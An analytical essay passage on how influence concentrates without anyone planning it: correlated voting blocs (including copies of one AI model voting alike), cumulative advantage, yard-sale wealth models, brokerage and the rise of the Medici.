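In a larger electorate, a surprisingly small group can have this effect. Suppose there are 101 voters, so a motion needs 51 votes to pass. If they all vote independently, any one of them is decisive only when the other 100 split 50–50. That happens in C(100,50) of the 2^100 possible divisions, a probability of about 0.080. *Square root voting system, optimal threshold and π* (2011) explains that this chance shrinks with the square root of the number of voters, so quadrupling the electorate only halves it.

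Now let eleven of the 101 always vote alike, and let k be the number of yes votes among the other ninety.

1. The eleven are decisive together if the motion fails without their votes and passes with them. It fails without them if k is at most 50, and passes with them if k + 11 is at least 51. So k must lie between 40 and 50.
2. On average k is 45, with a standard deviation of √(90 × 1/4), or about 4.7. The range from 40 to 50 therefore covers the most likely results. Adding up the binomial probabilities for those eleven values gives 0.754.
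3. In the remaining 0.246 of cases the ninety have already settled the matter, and half the time they settle it the way the eleven want. The eleven therefore succeed with probability 0.754 + 0.123 = 0.877.
4. An outsider, meaning one of the ninety, is decisive when the other 100 voters split 50–50. If the eleven vote yes, exactly 39 of the 89 other outsiders must also vote yes. If the eleven vote no, exactly 50 of the 89 must vote yes. Each of these results has the same probability, C(89,39)/2^89, so the outsider's chance of being decisive is about 0.043.

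The table splits each success rate into Barry's two parts. Rounding explains why one row is a point out.

| | Decisive | Lucky | Succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any voter, if all 101 are independent | 8% | 46% | 54% |
| The eleven, if their votes change together | 75% | 12% | 88% |
| One of the eleven, if only her vote changes | 5% | 83% | 88% |
| One of the other ninety | 4% | 48% | 52% |

The eleven have 11% of the votes and get their way 88% of the time. But each of them, acting alone, is less likely to decide the outcome than she was among 101 independent voters, because the other 100 split evenly less often when ten of them always vote with her. The title of Dowding's reply to his commentators, *Individually lucky, collectively powerful*, describes this case well. The eleven also do well on Barry's test of how much opposition an actor can beat. They can win when the others are 50 to 40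 against them, whereas a single voter can only break a tie.

A small group can do this because independent votes mostly cancel out. Among ninety people who vote by tossing a coin, the gap between yes and no is typically nine or ten votes, so eleven more people who always vote alike are enough to overturn it. Among a million such voters, the typical gap is about a thousand, so a thousand people who always voted alike would decide the result about two-thirds of the time.

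Real voters don't toss coins. *A Priori Voting Power* (Felsenthal and Machover, 2003) distinguishes this abstract kind of power from actual voting power, and discusses the objection that the abstract kind is worthless. The calculation describes evenly divided electorates. If each of the ninety votes yes with probability 0.6, the eleven are decisive only about 22% of the time, and in a landslide they hardly matter.

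It also shows why success is a poor guide to decisiveness once votes are correlated. When all votes are independent, success equals 1/2 plus half of decisiveness. *Effectiveness, Decisiveness and Success in Weighted Voting Systems* (2017) describes this relationship as peculiar to the Penrose-Banzhaf model. The relationship fails badly for a member of the eleven, who succeeds 88% of the time but could change the result by herself only 5% of the time.

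### Systematic luck

In an interview with Zan Boag for *New Philosopher*, Dowding said that two things led him to his view of luck. One was voting theory, in which some people always win because they are always in the majority, although each has only one vote. The other was a puzzle about British farmers after the Second World War. They made up about 2% of voters and were not especially concentrated in marginal constituencies, but both Conservative and Labour governments often did what they wanted. One explanation was that farming was strategically important, so the governments wanted much the same things as the farmers.

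Dowding calls it *systematic luck* when people get what they want because of their place in society, without having to act for it. He compares it to fortune or destiny more than to chance. His main example is capitalists, who keep what they have without intervening because governments that face elections and think short-term will not move to a socialist economy. He warns against a "blame fallacy", the inference that if some people are powerless, other people must be stopping them. He proposes testing whether capitalists are powerful or merely lucky by seeing whether they can respond when someone challenges their interests.

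Lukes and Haglund reply that much of this luck is power. An investor can put strangers out of work without knowing that they exist. Because a government's chances of re-election depend on what investors do, ministers adapt to them even if no investor has thought about politics. Power also does not always require action. Lukes and Haglund say the United States under George W. Bush showed its power by not ratifying the Kyoto protocol on climate change.

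They also give reasons to doubt that Dowding's test would catch all power. In the United States, companies face mild penalties for breaking the law when workers try to form a union, and they can usually hold out longer than the workers can. Workers who know this may never try. If they don't, we can't see how the company would have responded, so the company looks lucky.

Lukes and Haglund also complain that luck doesn't explain anything. At a single moment, people's positions in society may look arbitrary, but over time we can trace them to what people did. Countries with social democratic histories, such as those in Scandinavia, distribute income differently from other capitalist countries, although all of them need investment and face international competition. They conclude that the distribution of power is partly a political choice, and that calling it "luck" removes it from politics.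 In *A Social Analysis of Institutional Luck*, Timcke (2024) thinks this debate deserves to be better known, and argues that appeals to individual bad luck allow institutions to back out of their welfare commitments.

Boag read Dowding a passage in which Lukes and Haglund argue that chance alone cannot plausibly explain a systematic match between interests and outcomes. Dowding answered that he never equated luck with chance. Most people would call someone who wins $1 million at odds of a thousand to one luckier than someone who wins $1,000 at ten million to one, although the smaller win was far less likely. He agreed that power and privilege reproduce themselves, but he thought it important to distinguish privilege that people act to preserve from privilege that persists without such action, because stopping each requires a different intervention. A ban on lobbying, for example, would not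 affect a financier who benefits without having to lobby.

That is a good reason to keep the distinction, and it doesn't depend on the word "luck". Lukes has since restated his view that power is likely to explain why people under domination seem to acquiesce willingly, whereas Dowding, he says, appeals to luck.

This dispute is partly about words, but it also depends on whether the actions of the people who benefit change what others do. The investors' actions do, so Lukes and Haglund are right about them if power relations don't require intention. The farmers are different if the strategic explanation is correct, because governments would have supported them even if they had stayed silent. In that case, they benefited from a match of interests, which by itself gave them no power over anyone. Evidence that farmers' representatives had drafted the policy would change that verdict.

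Abizadeh (2025), in *Elicitory Structural Power and Agential Power*, goes further than Lukes and Haglund. He argues that someone can play a causal role in an outcome without making a difference to it. Suppose a motion passes by 71 to 30 with the eleven in favour. It would still have passed, by 60 to 41, if they had all voted no, so they were not decisive even together, but it seems reasonable to say that they helped to pass it. Abizadeh also defends a category of power in which the outcome comes about without the agent playing any causal role. This category seems to cover much of what Barry called luck, which makes it harder to say how the farmers differ from the investors.

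### Copies of one model

Many copies of one AI model can behave like the eleven. Suppose a company has 101 shareholders with equal stakes, and eleven of them, who have never met, each let an AI assistant vote for them. Each tells the assistant to support whatever is best for the company in the long run, and all eleven assistants run on the same model. If the copies reach the same conclusion each time, the figures in the table apply.

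Each of the eleven shareholders could take her vote back, but that would change the outcome only about 5% of the time. The company that makes the model could change all eleven votes at once by retraining it, and votes that change together are decisive 75% of the time. On Barry's definition, the company could have power over the result even if it doesn't know that the shareholders' meeting exists, because power is an ability that its holder need not use. If the company never changes the votes, whatever the model tends to favour wins 88% of the time, even if nobody chose that tendency.

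Copies won't always agree, since their users give them different instructions and models usually generate their answers partly at random. But the effect persists despite a fair amount of disagreement. Suppose each copy follows the shared tendency four times out of five and decides by its own coin toss the rest of the time. The side the tendency favours still wins about 82% of votes. Researchers can measure how closely real models match one another.

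Competition between models helps more. If another eleven shareholders use a different model, each group of eleven is decisive about 49% of the time instead of 75%, provided the two models' votes are independent. Different brand names do not guarantee that independence.

The harm can be greater where there is no vote. Suppose a borrower needs a loan from any one of eleven lenders, and each refuses her with probability 1/2. If the lenders judge independently, all eleven refuse her about once in two thousand times. If they all use the same model and it gives them the same answer, all eleven refuse her half the time. No lender has become stricter, but a borrower whom one lender refuses can no longer get a loan from any of the others.

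### What happens when the questions change

If the eleven had voted alike by chance, the pattern would very probably break at the next vote, since eleven coins all land the same way only about once in a thousand tosses. But chance patterns are easy to find afterwards. Three yes-or-no votes can produce only eight different voting records, so among 101 voters at least thirteen must share the same record. Anyone who read the minutes of three such votes would therefore find a "bloc" of thirteen people who had never disagreed. To test whether something other than chance united them, the reader would have to write down the thirteen names and wait for the fourth vote, when chance alone should split them roughly in half.

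People's interests change less than the results of coin tosses, so a chance alignment between them can last longer. Klößner and Schmidtchen (2013), in *The Geometry of the State Space, Correlated Voting of Independent Voters*, show that the votes of independent voters can be correlated because of the set of situations they vote on. For example, one member of a planning committee may care only about cost and another only about noise. As long as every cheap proposal is also quiet, they vote together and look like allies. When someone proposes a cheap but noisy airfield, they vote differently. A chance alignment should therefore last about as long as new questions keep affecting both interests in the same way. If the chair chose proposals to keep the two members voting together, their agreement would no longer be due to chance.

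A common cause works differently, because it also affects how the parties respond to new questions. Copies of one model will tend to agree about the airfield even if nobody had thought of it when the company trained the model, since the same training produces each copy's answer. They should keep agreeing when the subject changes, as long as the shared training affects their answers, but agree less on subjects where users' instructions matter more. Their shared position could also change overnight, since an update to the model changes every copy that receives it.

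Lukes and Haglund are therefore right that when outcomes keep matching some people's interests, the match calls for an explanation other than chance. But the people who benefit may not be causing it. The eleven shareholders would keep winning on one subject after another because of a training process that none of them influenced. Agreement across subjects might also come from a secret pact or from each party's expectations of the others. One way to check is to give some of the eleven a different model and see whether they still vote with the rest.

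A chance alignment can still do lasting damage if it holds for one important vote. Suppose the eleven agree by accident just once, on a motion to give their shares double votes. They will disagree again at the next meeting, but their shares will keep the double votes they gained by luck. Lukes and Haglund quote the political scientist Paul Pierson's observation that actors can use political power to change the rules in ways designed to increase their power.

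## By what mechanisms does influence pile up when nobody plans it?

If the eleven shareholders won double votes by accident, they would hold 22 of 112 votes instead of 11 of 101. The next time they agreed, they would need 35 allies among the other ninety rather than 40. One lucky win would make the next one easier, and that win could bring a further advantage. Elster would still demand a mechanism, and mathematicians, physicists and social scientists have worked out several in enough detail to meet that demand. In each, people can follow a simple rule for their own reasons without thinking about who will end up with power.

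### Advantage that brings more advantage

In 1968 the sociologist Robert Merton described how scientists give extra credit to colleagues who are already famous. When a Nobel laureate and an unknown researcher make the same discovery, people tend to remember the laureate. The credit brings better students and more money, which help produce the next discovery. Merton called this the Matthew effect, after the verse in Matthew's gospel that promises more to those who already have. *Cumulative advantage* is the general term for a process in which having more of something raises the chance of gaining still more.

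The simplest model is an urn that the mathematician George Pólya studied. It starts with one red ball and one blue ball. Someone repeatedly draws a ball at random, puts it back and adds another of the same colour. If the first draw is red, the urn then holds two reds and a blue, so the next draw is red with probability 2/3. Three reds in a row have probability 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/4, which is twice the chance of three heads in a row.

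After many draws red's share settles, and every final share is equally likely, so one colour or the other ends with at least 90% of the balls one time in five. The early draws matter most. An urn that starts with fifty balls of each colour will usually end within ten percentage points of an even split. Dominance is also rarer when there are more competitors. With ten colours and one ball of each at the start, the largest colour ends with about 29% on average, and the chance that any colour gets more than half is only 2%.

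In Pólya's urn, a colour with 60% of the balls gets the next ball 60% of the time, so on average its share stays the same. We can make the feedback stronger or weaker by raising each party's holdings to a power g. Suppose one firm has 60 customers and its only rival has 40. The next customer picks the larger firm with probability 60^g / (60^g + 40^g). At g = 1/2 this is 55%, less than the firm's current share, so its share tends to shrink. At g = 2 it is 69%, so its share tends to grow, and as it grows the firm attracts an even higher proportion of new customers.

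Oliveira summarizes the proven long-run results in *The Onset of Dominance in Balls-in-Bins Processes with Feedback*. If g is below 1, the parties end up with equal shares. If g is exactly 1, the shares settle at random values, as in Pólya's urn. If g is above 1, one party gets every new ball from some point on.

That time can be far off. Oliveira shows that, with two parties, the chance of the eventual loser still having a sizeable share after n balls shrinks in proportion to n^(1−g). With g = 1.1, that chance only halves between a thousand balls and a million. But once there are many balls, a party with 52% of them is very unlikely ever to fall back to 51%. A market could therefore look competitive for years even though its customers follow a rule that leads to monopoly, and by the time a clear leader appeared, its rivals might be unable to catch up.

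Pólya's urn has a fixed number of competitors, but many real networks keep growing. In *preferential attachment*, each new member of the network, or node, links to one existing node. The probability that it links to a given node is proportional to that node's number of links raised to the power g. The new node might be a paper that cites an older paper, or an AI agent that picks another agent to consult. *Connectivity of Growing Random Networks* (Krapivsky, Redner and Leyvraz, 2000) derives how well connected the top node becomes. The last column below follows from the paper's formulas, ignoring constant factors.

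| g | Chance that a firm with 60 of 100 customers gets the next one | Growth in the top node's links as a network grows from 1,000 nodes to 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 55% | about 4 times |
| 1 | 60% | about 32 times |
| 2 | 69% | about 1,000 times |

A single node takes nearly all the links only when g is above 1. At g = 1, the network is very unequal, and two-thirds of nodes never attract a link. But when the network grows a thousandfold, the top node's links grow only 32-fold, so its share of all links keeps falling. When g is above 2, the first node can receive every link ever made. At g = 3, the formula gives this a probability of about 27%.

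A rich-get-richer process therefore concentrates influence only if the feedback is stronger than proportional, or if there are few competitors and one of them gets lucky early.

It can be hard to tell how strong the feedback is. Krapivsky and colleagues compared their results with records of 783,339 scientific papers, which had received 6,716,198 citations. The most cited paper had 8,904, or about 0.13% of the total. The data fitted both a g of about 0.86 and a rule that becomes proportional for papers with many citations. At least in this case, neither rule would let one paper collect most of the citations.

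Crowding tends to keep the feedback weak. When a popular restaurant has a queue, some would-be diners go next door. Connecting rival networks does the same. If a customer of a small phone company can call everyone on the large one, she has less reason to switch.

Letting people leave doesn't necessarily stop influence from piling up. Suppose a thousand people in a town each subscribe to one of several newspapers, and every day a random subscriber switches to whatever another random subscriber reads. No paper has an advantage, because each is as likely to gain a reader as to lose one. But once a paper has no readers, there is nobody left to copy, so it can't recover. Eventually the whole town reads the same paper. A few subscribers who choose for themselves would be enough to bring the other papers back.

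### Forty-eight songs in eight worlds

A real hit song has only one history, so researchers can't check whether another song would have won if the first listeners had been different. For *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) created several histories by building a website called MusicLab. Its 14,341 participants, most of them from a website popular with teenagers, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download them for free.

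The researchers ran the experiment twice, with about 7,000 people each time. In each run they randomly assigned a fifth of the participants to an independent group, who saw only the names of the bands and songs. They divided the rest among eight "worlds" of about 700 people each, where participants could also see how many earlier participants in their own world had downloaded each song. Every song started with zero downloads in every world.

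In both runs, downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds than in the independent group. Success was also harder to predict, since a song's share of downloads differed more between two worlds than between two random halves of the independent group. The songs most popular in the independent group rarely did badly, and the least popular rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. A song in the first run averaged only about 17 downloads per world, so a few early listeners could noticeably change its count.

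In the first run, each participant saw the songs in a random order. In the second, participants in the eight worlds saw a single list with the most downloaded song at the top, and both inequality and unpredictability increased. Comparing the two runs gives weaker evidence than comparing groups within a run, because the researchers did not assign people to the runs at random. Participants were 36% female in the first run and 74% female in the second. Salganik and colleagues do not believe the differences in recruitment had much effect.

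They also found that inequality in each world had become fairly stable by the end. That looks more like Pólya's urn than a slide towards monopoly, but Oliveira's result suggests that 700 people may be too few to tell the two apart.

MusicLab shows that people who see one another's choices can produce an unequal and partly arbitrary result without agreeing on anything. It also suggests that a website's designer can make success more unequal by sorting a list by popularity, even if she prefers none of the songs and thinks she is only choosing a convenient layout. It doesn't show that anyone gained power, because a song with many downloads has no power over its listeners.

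Salganik and colleagues point out that success in such a market will seem predictable in retrospect. Someone who knew only one world's chart could have explained why its top song was bound to win. People can easily make the same mistake about a dominant company, and they are even more likely to be wrong when they look for a plan behind its rise, because the company did benefit from every step.

### Fair bets that leave one winner

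In the *yard-sale model*, wealth ends up with a single owner even though everyone has the same odds. The physicist Anirban Chakraborti introduced it in 2002. Two people meet at random and toss a fair coin for a fixed fraction of the poorer one's wealth. The coin toss represents mistakes in ordinary trade, where one side often pays slightly too much, and the stake is limited because few people risk everything they own. The Pudding's *Why the super rich are inevitable* (2022) illustrates the model with a room of 100 people who each start with $1,000 and bet up to 20% of it.

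Suppose Ann has £100, Bob has £10,000, and each bet is for 20% of Ann's wealth. If she wins, she has £120. If she then loses, she pays Bob £24 and has £96. Losing first and winning second gives the same result, since she drops to £80 and then gains £16. One win and one loss leave her with 96% of what she had, and ten of each leave her with 66%.

Each bet is still fair. After two bets Ann is equally likely to have £144, £96, £96 or £64, which is £100 on average. But she is below £100 in three of the four cases, and the average stays at £100 only because of the case in which she wins twice. After twenty bets she will be below £100 about 75% of the time. The bets hardly affect Bob, because £20 is 0.2% of his wealth and he can survive a long run of losses.

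With many people, everyone except the richest is sometimes the poorer party and tends to lose ground to those above. *Oligarchy as a Phase Transition* (Boghosian, Devitt-Lee and colleagues, 2015) reviews a proof that inequality in this model never decreases and approaches its maximum, where one person has everything.

Terms that slightly favor the poorer party may not prevent this. In Scientific American's *Is Inequality Inevitable?*, Bruce Boghosian, a mathematician at Tufts University, describes a version in which the poorer party gains 20% of her wealth on heads but loses only 17% on tails. If she has $100, she gains $1.50 on average from a single bet, yet five wins and five losses leave her with $98.02. When 1,000 simulated people play by this rule, one still ends up with practically all the wealth.

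Boghosian and colleagues then return to equal stakes and add a flat tax on wealth, sharing the proceeds equally among everyone. As long as the coin is fair, any such tax is enough to prevent a single owner. But rich people also tend to get cheaper loans and better financial advice, so the researchers tilt the coin towards the richer party, by more when the gap in wealth is larger. Write t for the strength of redistribution and z for the strength of this advantage. The outcome depends on which is larger:

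- If z is less than t, no tiny group holds a lasting share of the total.
- If z is greater than t, a vanishingly small group ends up with a fraction 1 − t/z of all wealth. If z is 10% larger than t, the group holds about 9%. If z is twice t, it holds half.

*Twenty-five years of random asset exchange modeling* (2023) explains the threshold as a balance between two flows. The advantage works like a tax on everyone outside the tiny group, and redistribution works like a tax on the group.

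The group's share starts from zero and grows as z rises past t, so there would be some warning of the change. In an earlier model by Cristian Moukarzel and others, by contrast, the richer party had the same edge however small the gap in wealth, and the economy went straight to a single owner when that edge passed its critical value.

Another possible remedy is to limit how much people stake. *Limiting risk to reduce inequality* (Giordano, Cortés and colleagues, 2025) simulates 1,000 people who each risk a different fraction of their wealth, and caps that fraction. With a fair coin, the cap only delayed the point at which one person owned everything. With a coin weighted so that a much poorer party won about 60% of the time, a lower cap reduced inequality in the long run. The cap therefore helps only when something else favours the poor.

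No real economy has one owner, and *On the Statistical Physics of Wealth Distribution* (2025) notes that the pure model's end state does not adequately describe real wealth data. Boghosian's group gets a much closer match by adding redistribution, the advantage of the rich, and debt. According to Scientific American, this model fits the distribution of US household wealth to within a sixth of a per cent over three decades. The best fit for 2016 has redistribution at 0.036 and the advantage of the rich at 0.050. In the simpler formula without debt, those values would give a tiny group 28% of all wealth.

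A close fit is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a model with three adjustable numbers can match many smooth curves. Inheritance or higher returns on large fortunes might produce the same curve. Boghosian and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out production and consumption.

That omission matters because wages can partly substitute for redistribution. Suppose one person in a group of 100 owns the group's entire wealth of £100,000, and each of the 100 then saves £10 from a month's wages. The total rises by 1%, and the rich person's share falls from 100% to 99%, almost exactly as if the state had taxed her fortune at 1% and shared out the money. If labour came to earn a much smaller share of income, as *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes, this effect would shrink even if the tax system stayed the same.

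### Backing whoever others will back

People in the yard-sale model don't need to know anything about one another, but in politics and large organisations people watch each other closely because they suffer if they end up on the losing side.

Suppose the ten division heads of a company must publicly back either A or B as the next chief executive. All ten prefer B. Each would gain 2 points of satisfaction from backing B, but anyone who backs the loser loses 10 points of influence. If a head thinks A will win with probability p, her expected net loss is 10 × (1 − p) points if she backs A and 10p − 2 points if she backs B. She therefore does better to back A whenever p is above 0.6.

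If all ten expect A to win, they all back A, and A wins. The same is true of B. Their preferences are the same in both cases, so the result depends on what they expect of one another. If backing B gave each of them more than 10 points of satisfaction, they would back B whatever they expected. These expectations therefore matter most when people care moderately about the outcome and a great deal about their own position.

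*Preference falsification* is the economist Timur Kuran's term for misrepresenting what you want because of social pressure. He used the idea to explain why the 1989 revolutions in Eastern Europe surprised almost everyone. Many citizens had hidden their dislike of their governments, so each of them underestimated how many others felt the same.

A small difference between people can decide whether such a government falls. Suppose A is now in charge and each of the ten heads would speak out against A once enough colleagues had done so. The boldest needs nobody to go first, the next needs one colleague, the next two, and so on up to nine. The boldest speaks, which is enough for the second, and soon all ten have spoken. Now suppose the second head needs two colleagues instead of one. Then only the boldest speaks. In both cases, even an honest opinion poll would find that all ten preferred B.

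This mechanism concentrates power when winning gives the winner more ways to reward and punish. If A uses the job to treat opponents more harshly, so that heads lose 20 points for backing the loser, they will back A once they think A has a 55% chance of winning. This strengthens A's position even though nobody likes A more than before.

The AI researcher Richard Ngo describes a broader version, which he calls a *consensus of power*. It consists of the norms that everyone in a ruling elite knows the others will follow, and the expectations of powerful people count for more. People may enforce a norm they dislike because others might punish them if they don't. Ngo calls this an "emergent conspiracy" of people who independently do what they expect others to support. In the terms used here, it is tacit coordination rather than a conspiracy.

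Ngo also explains how one might tell a conspiracy from a consensus. The leaders of a conspiracy can plan ahead and carry out complicated strategies, but it may collapse if someone exposes or removes them. A consensus would survive the removal of any one member, but its members respond slowly to anything unfamiliar and find it hard to change course, since nobody wants to move first. When they do change, they may all change at once. Ngo gives an emperor's court as an example of a consensus that not even its central figure controls. Courtiers decide what reaches the emperor by guessing what he and the other courtiers will tolerate, and he may end up as a figurehead who hears only what he wants to hear.

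Ngo admits that he lacks a precise definition of the ruling elite and a formal model of how such a consensus works. The idea is also easy to abuse. Because we can't observe private preferences directly, unanimous support looks the same whether people are sincere or afraid, and anyone who dislikes an elite's opinions can claim that its members don't really hold them. Better evidence would come from a secret ballot, or from what people do when the threat of punishment disappears.

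A secret ballot is also a remedy. If nobody could find out how the ten division heads had voted, none of them would be penalized for backing the loser, and B would win ten to none. Power that depends on people expecting one another to support it can therefore be more fragile than it looks. But while people expect it to last, they behave much like the tenants who never dispute their rent because no tenant has ever won.

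### The party in the middle

A party can also gain influence without being rich or popular if it is a *broker*, the only link between groups that have no direct contact with one another.

Suppose two valleys of ten households each are linked only by a carter who knows one household in each valley. Then 10 × 10 = 100 pairs of households can trade with each other only through her. If she links five such valleys in the same way, there are ten pairs of valleys, so 1,000 pairs of households depend on her. Going from two contacts to five increases the number of dependent pairs tenfold.

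A carter who trades between hill farmers and people on the coast can become powerful without the households ever agreeing to it. The farmers deal with her because she brings salt, and the people on the coast because she brings wool. Each group can be satisfied with the service while she gains from both. She also learns what each side wants and decides which requests to pass on, which gives her power over both.

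The carter can charge more when it is harder to move goods without her. Suppose a load of wool is worth £100 more on the coast than in the hills. If there is no other way to get it there, she can keep most of the £100. If a farmer could take the wool himself at a cost of £20 in lost time, she can't charge him more than £20. Competition from a second carter on the same route would push the price down towards the cost of the journey.

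Brokerage leads to concentration when most of the outcomes that matter depend on one broker and the groups she links can't easily connect without her. They might distrust each other, speak different languages or use incompatible software. Without such barriers, a broker can lose her position quickly, because a single marriage between the groups may give them another route. The Medici family in Renaissance Florence is the best-known historical case of brokers who became rulers. A broker who understands her position also has a reason to keep the groups apart. If she does so, she is carrying out a plan, although she may have become a broker without one.

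Brokerage and cumulative advantage can reinforce each other. Suppose people in a sixth valley want to trade with as many households as possible and have to choose between a carter who serves five valleys, with fifty households in total, and a rival who serves two, with twenty. If every newcomer makes the same comparison, the larger broker gets all of them, which is stronger feedback than any value of g in the table.

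### Resistance, coalitions and law

These models mostly treat the people who lose influence as passive, but real people often notice what is happening to them. Ann, for instance, could stop betting. Boghosian compares the free market to a casino that one can never leave, and people who need food and housing can't stop trading altogether. But they can refuse particular terms, move away or go on strike. Foucault argued that resistance helps to explain what the powerful do, but the calculations above leave it out.

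People can also coordinate explicitly to protect themselves against this unplanned concentration. Suppose that 100 people in Ann's position agree to share their wins and losses equally. Because their bets are separate, the results mostly cancel out, and the typical change in each person's wealth falls from 20% to 2% per round. The drift against them is proportional to the square of that figure, so it falls a hundredfold, from about 2% per round to about 0.02%. Trade unions, co-operatives and mutual insurance work partly in this way.

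A coalition against a leader can also increase concentration. Suppose three firms have 40, 30 and 30 customers, and g = 2. The leader has a 47% chance of getting the next customer. If its two rivals merge, the new firm has 60 customers and a 69% chance of getting the next one. The merger displaces the old leader, but it leaves two firms instead of three and a stronger tendency towards monopoly.

Law appears in the yard-sale model only as a tax rate, although the model also assumes that someone enforces the bets. Legislators can also require phone companies to connect to one another, stop a dominant firm from buying its rivals, or protect the secrecy of a ballot. These laws change the rules that produce concentration, which may work better than repeatedly correcting the result with a tax.

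For the same reason, treating t and z as facts of nature is misleading. Boghosian's article suggests that after the Soviet Union broke up, its former republics became partial oligarchies because governments cut redistribution while sudden privatisation and deregulation increased the advantages of wealth. That may describe the result well, but governments decided to privatise, and particular people acquired the assets. The model would give the same result whether or not those people had conspired, so a historian would have to study the sales records to find out.

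The threshold also offers less protection if rich people can lower redistribution. Suppose redistribution is at 0.05 and the advantage of wealth is at 0.04, so no tiny group holds a lasting share of wealth. If rich people then successfully lobby to cut redistribution to 0.02, the formula gives such a group half of all wealth. But growing inequality may also lead voters to demand more redistribution. Which response is stronger depends on how well each side can organise, which the models leave out because they hold both numbers fixed.

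## Has power concentrated this way among people?

The Medici, the banking family that took over the republic of Florence in 1434, were a real counterpart to the carter who links two valleys. Florentine clerks and letter-writers left unusually full records of who married, employed and lent money to whom, so researchers can test explanations of the family's rise against what people did.

### The Medici and their enemies' marriages

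In *Robust Action and the Rise of the Medici, 1400-1434*, Padgett and Ansell (1993) identified 215 families in Florence's political elite. Dale Kent's history of the period records at least one marriage or business tie for 92 of them. Padgett and Ansell mapped nine kinds of relation, including marriage, trade, partnership and loans.

Median family wealth was about the same among the Medici's supporters (20,874 florins) and the oligarchs they opposed (21,053 florins). The Medici also had many old families on their side, though people at the time thought they stood for "new men", whose families had only recently become eligible for office, against a rich old oligarchy.

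The two sides differed much more in their ties. The oligarchs had married one another so often that each family had several allies to consult and several possible leaders to follow. The Medici's supporters had few ties to anyone except the Medici. A family that had married into the Medici typically had marriage ties to only two other families in the data. For families that had married into two comparable groups of leading oligarchs, the figures were 4.5 and 6.5.

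The Medici party also had two groups that rarely met. The Medici married into old families from other parts of the city and did business with new men near home. Only 14% of their marriages were within their own quarter, San Giovanni, compared with 59% of their business ties. The old families despised the new men, so the two groups were unlikely to combine against the Medici.

Padgett and Ansell argue that Cosimo de' Medici, the head of the family in 1434, did not design this network. They think his opponents largely created it:

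1. In 1378 the wool workers, known as the Ciompi, revolted and briefly took over the state. Some old families, including the Medici, collaborated with them or with the guild government that followed.
2. The oligarchs returned to power in 1382 and refused to marry the collaborators. In 1394 a respected moderate went into permanent exile for trying to save a marriage agreement with the disgraced Alberti family.
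3. The oligarchs also married into wavering families to keep them away from the outcasts. Between 1395 and 1420, the leading oligarch families made at least 18 marriages in San Giovanni. The Medici made none there that Padgett and Ansell can date to those years.
4. The outcast families could either marry beneath them or marry other outcasts elsewhere in the city. The Medici mostly did the second.
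5. In the 1420s the oligarchs began to let the Medici marry back in. Padgett and Ansell attribute this partly to Vieri de' Medici, who had persuaded a rebellious crowd to put down its weapons in 1393. The Medici were now the only major family with ties to both the oligarchs and the outcasts.
6. Wars against Milan and Lucca between 1424 and 1433 brought ruinous taxes. New men organised in religious brotherhoods to protect themselves, and the oligarchs abolished the brotherhoods. The new men then needed a patron, and only the Medici were free to help. At least 90% of the new men who had business or political ties to the Medici became active supporters.

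The oligarchs deliberately shunned the collaborators, and sometimes pressured one another to do so, but they did not plan to leave one family, the Medici, in the middle. The first evidence Padgett and Ansell find of the Medici deliberately coordinating to manipulate elections dates from 1427.

The network's value became clear in September 1434. The oligarchs had exiled Cosimo the year before, and their leader, Rinaldo Albizzi, now called on his allies to bring troops and seize the government. Only some of them came, and after consulting one another they began to drift away. The Medici's supporters quickly gathered to defend the city hall, although Cosimo was still in Venice. He came home in triumph, and the oligarchs went into exile.

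Padgett and Ansell's claim that Cosimo had no grand design is hard to verify. A contemporary biographer wrote that he liked to make it appear that someone else had started whatever he wanted done. Such a man would leave few written plans even if he had a grand design, so the lack of them is weak evidence that he had none. The dates support the claim better, because the oligarchs began to shun the Medici before Cosimo was born in 1389 and made many of their marriages in San Giovanni while he was a child or a young man.

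By the early 1430s the Medici seem to have understood the value of their marriage network. All four of the marriages that Padgett and Ansell can date to those years were in Santo Spirito, a quarter the oligarchs had neglected. Four marriages aren't many, but later records support the same reading. Cosimo's grandson Lorenzo helped to arrange marriages among the family's leading allies later in the century, witnessed them and sometimes paid the dowry. Of 14 marriages that his personal secretary registered, 12 joined families from different quarters. Marriage between quarters, which the oligarchs had once forced on the Medici, had apparently become government policy.

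### How one crown beat the rest

In *The Civilizing Process* (1939), the sociologist Norbert Elias described a similar process on a much larger scale, in which French lords fought one another for land and their rival lordships became a single kingdom. Elwell's *Norbert Elias* summarises the result as states that eventually monopolised violence and taxation. Elias relied on historical narrative and had no network data like Padgett and Ansell's.

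Early in the twelfth century, King Louis VI was still fighting the lords of castles within a day's ride of Paris. By about 1500 no noble in France could match the king. Elias attributed this change to what he called the monopoly mechanism. A lord has a reason to expand even if he only wants to keep what he has, because if one of his neighbours conquers another, he then lives next to someone twice as strong. Each conquest also brings land, which provides the men and money for the next war.

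Suppose there are sixteen equal lordships, and whenever two lords fight, the winner takes all the loser's land. After fifteen wars only one lord is left, even if a coin toss decides each war. A single winner emerges without any strong feedback because defeated lords drop out. This happens only if defeated lords don't come back, winners don't divide their land, and weaker lords don't unite against the strongest.

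In France, the winners often divided their land. Kings gave provinces to younger sons, whose descendants could become rivals, and Elias devotes a chapter to how princes began competing again. The dukes of Burgundy were the most dangerous. Luck helped end the threat. Duke Charles the Bold died in battle in 1477 and left only a daughter, so Louis XI seized the duchy.

In the German lands, hundreds of small territories survived into the eighteenth century. No single crown conquered Europe either, partly because other states repeatedly allied against whichever ruler looked strongest. Goudsblom (1994), in *The Theory of the Civilizing Process and Its Discontents*, lists four connected objections to Elias's theory. The first is that it is teleological, meaning that it treats the outcome as a goal towards which history was moving. The objection is fair if Elias means that his mechanism makes one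 crown inevitable. It is less damaging if he is describing what tends to happen when losers can't recover and the remaining rivals can't combine, and his comparison of France with England and Germany suggests that he knew the outcome could vary.

The French kings planned their sieges, marriages and confiscations, but Louis VI can't have planned the kingdom of 1500. The kings could also turn an accident into a policy. During the Hundred Years' War they raised special taxes to meet emergencies, which lasted so long that people got used to paying. After 1439 Charles VII kept collecting the main tax without asking for fresh consent, and from 1445 he used the money to pay a standing army, which made the tax harder to refuse.

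Elias also noticed that a king was strongest when the nobles and the townspeople were evenly matched, because each side needed his support against the other. The Medici gained in the same way from the hostility between old families and new men.

### A veto that nobody casts

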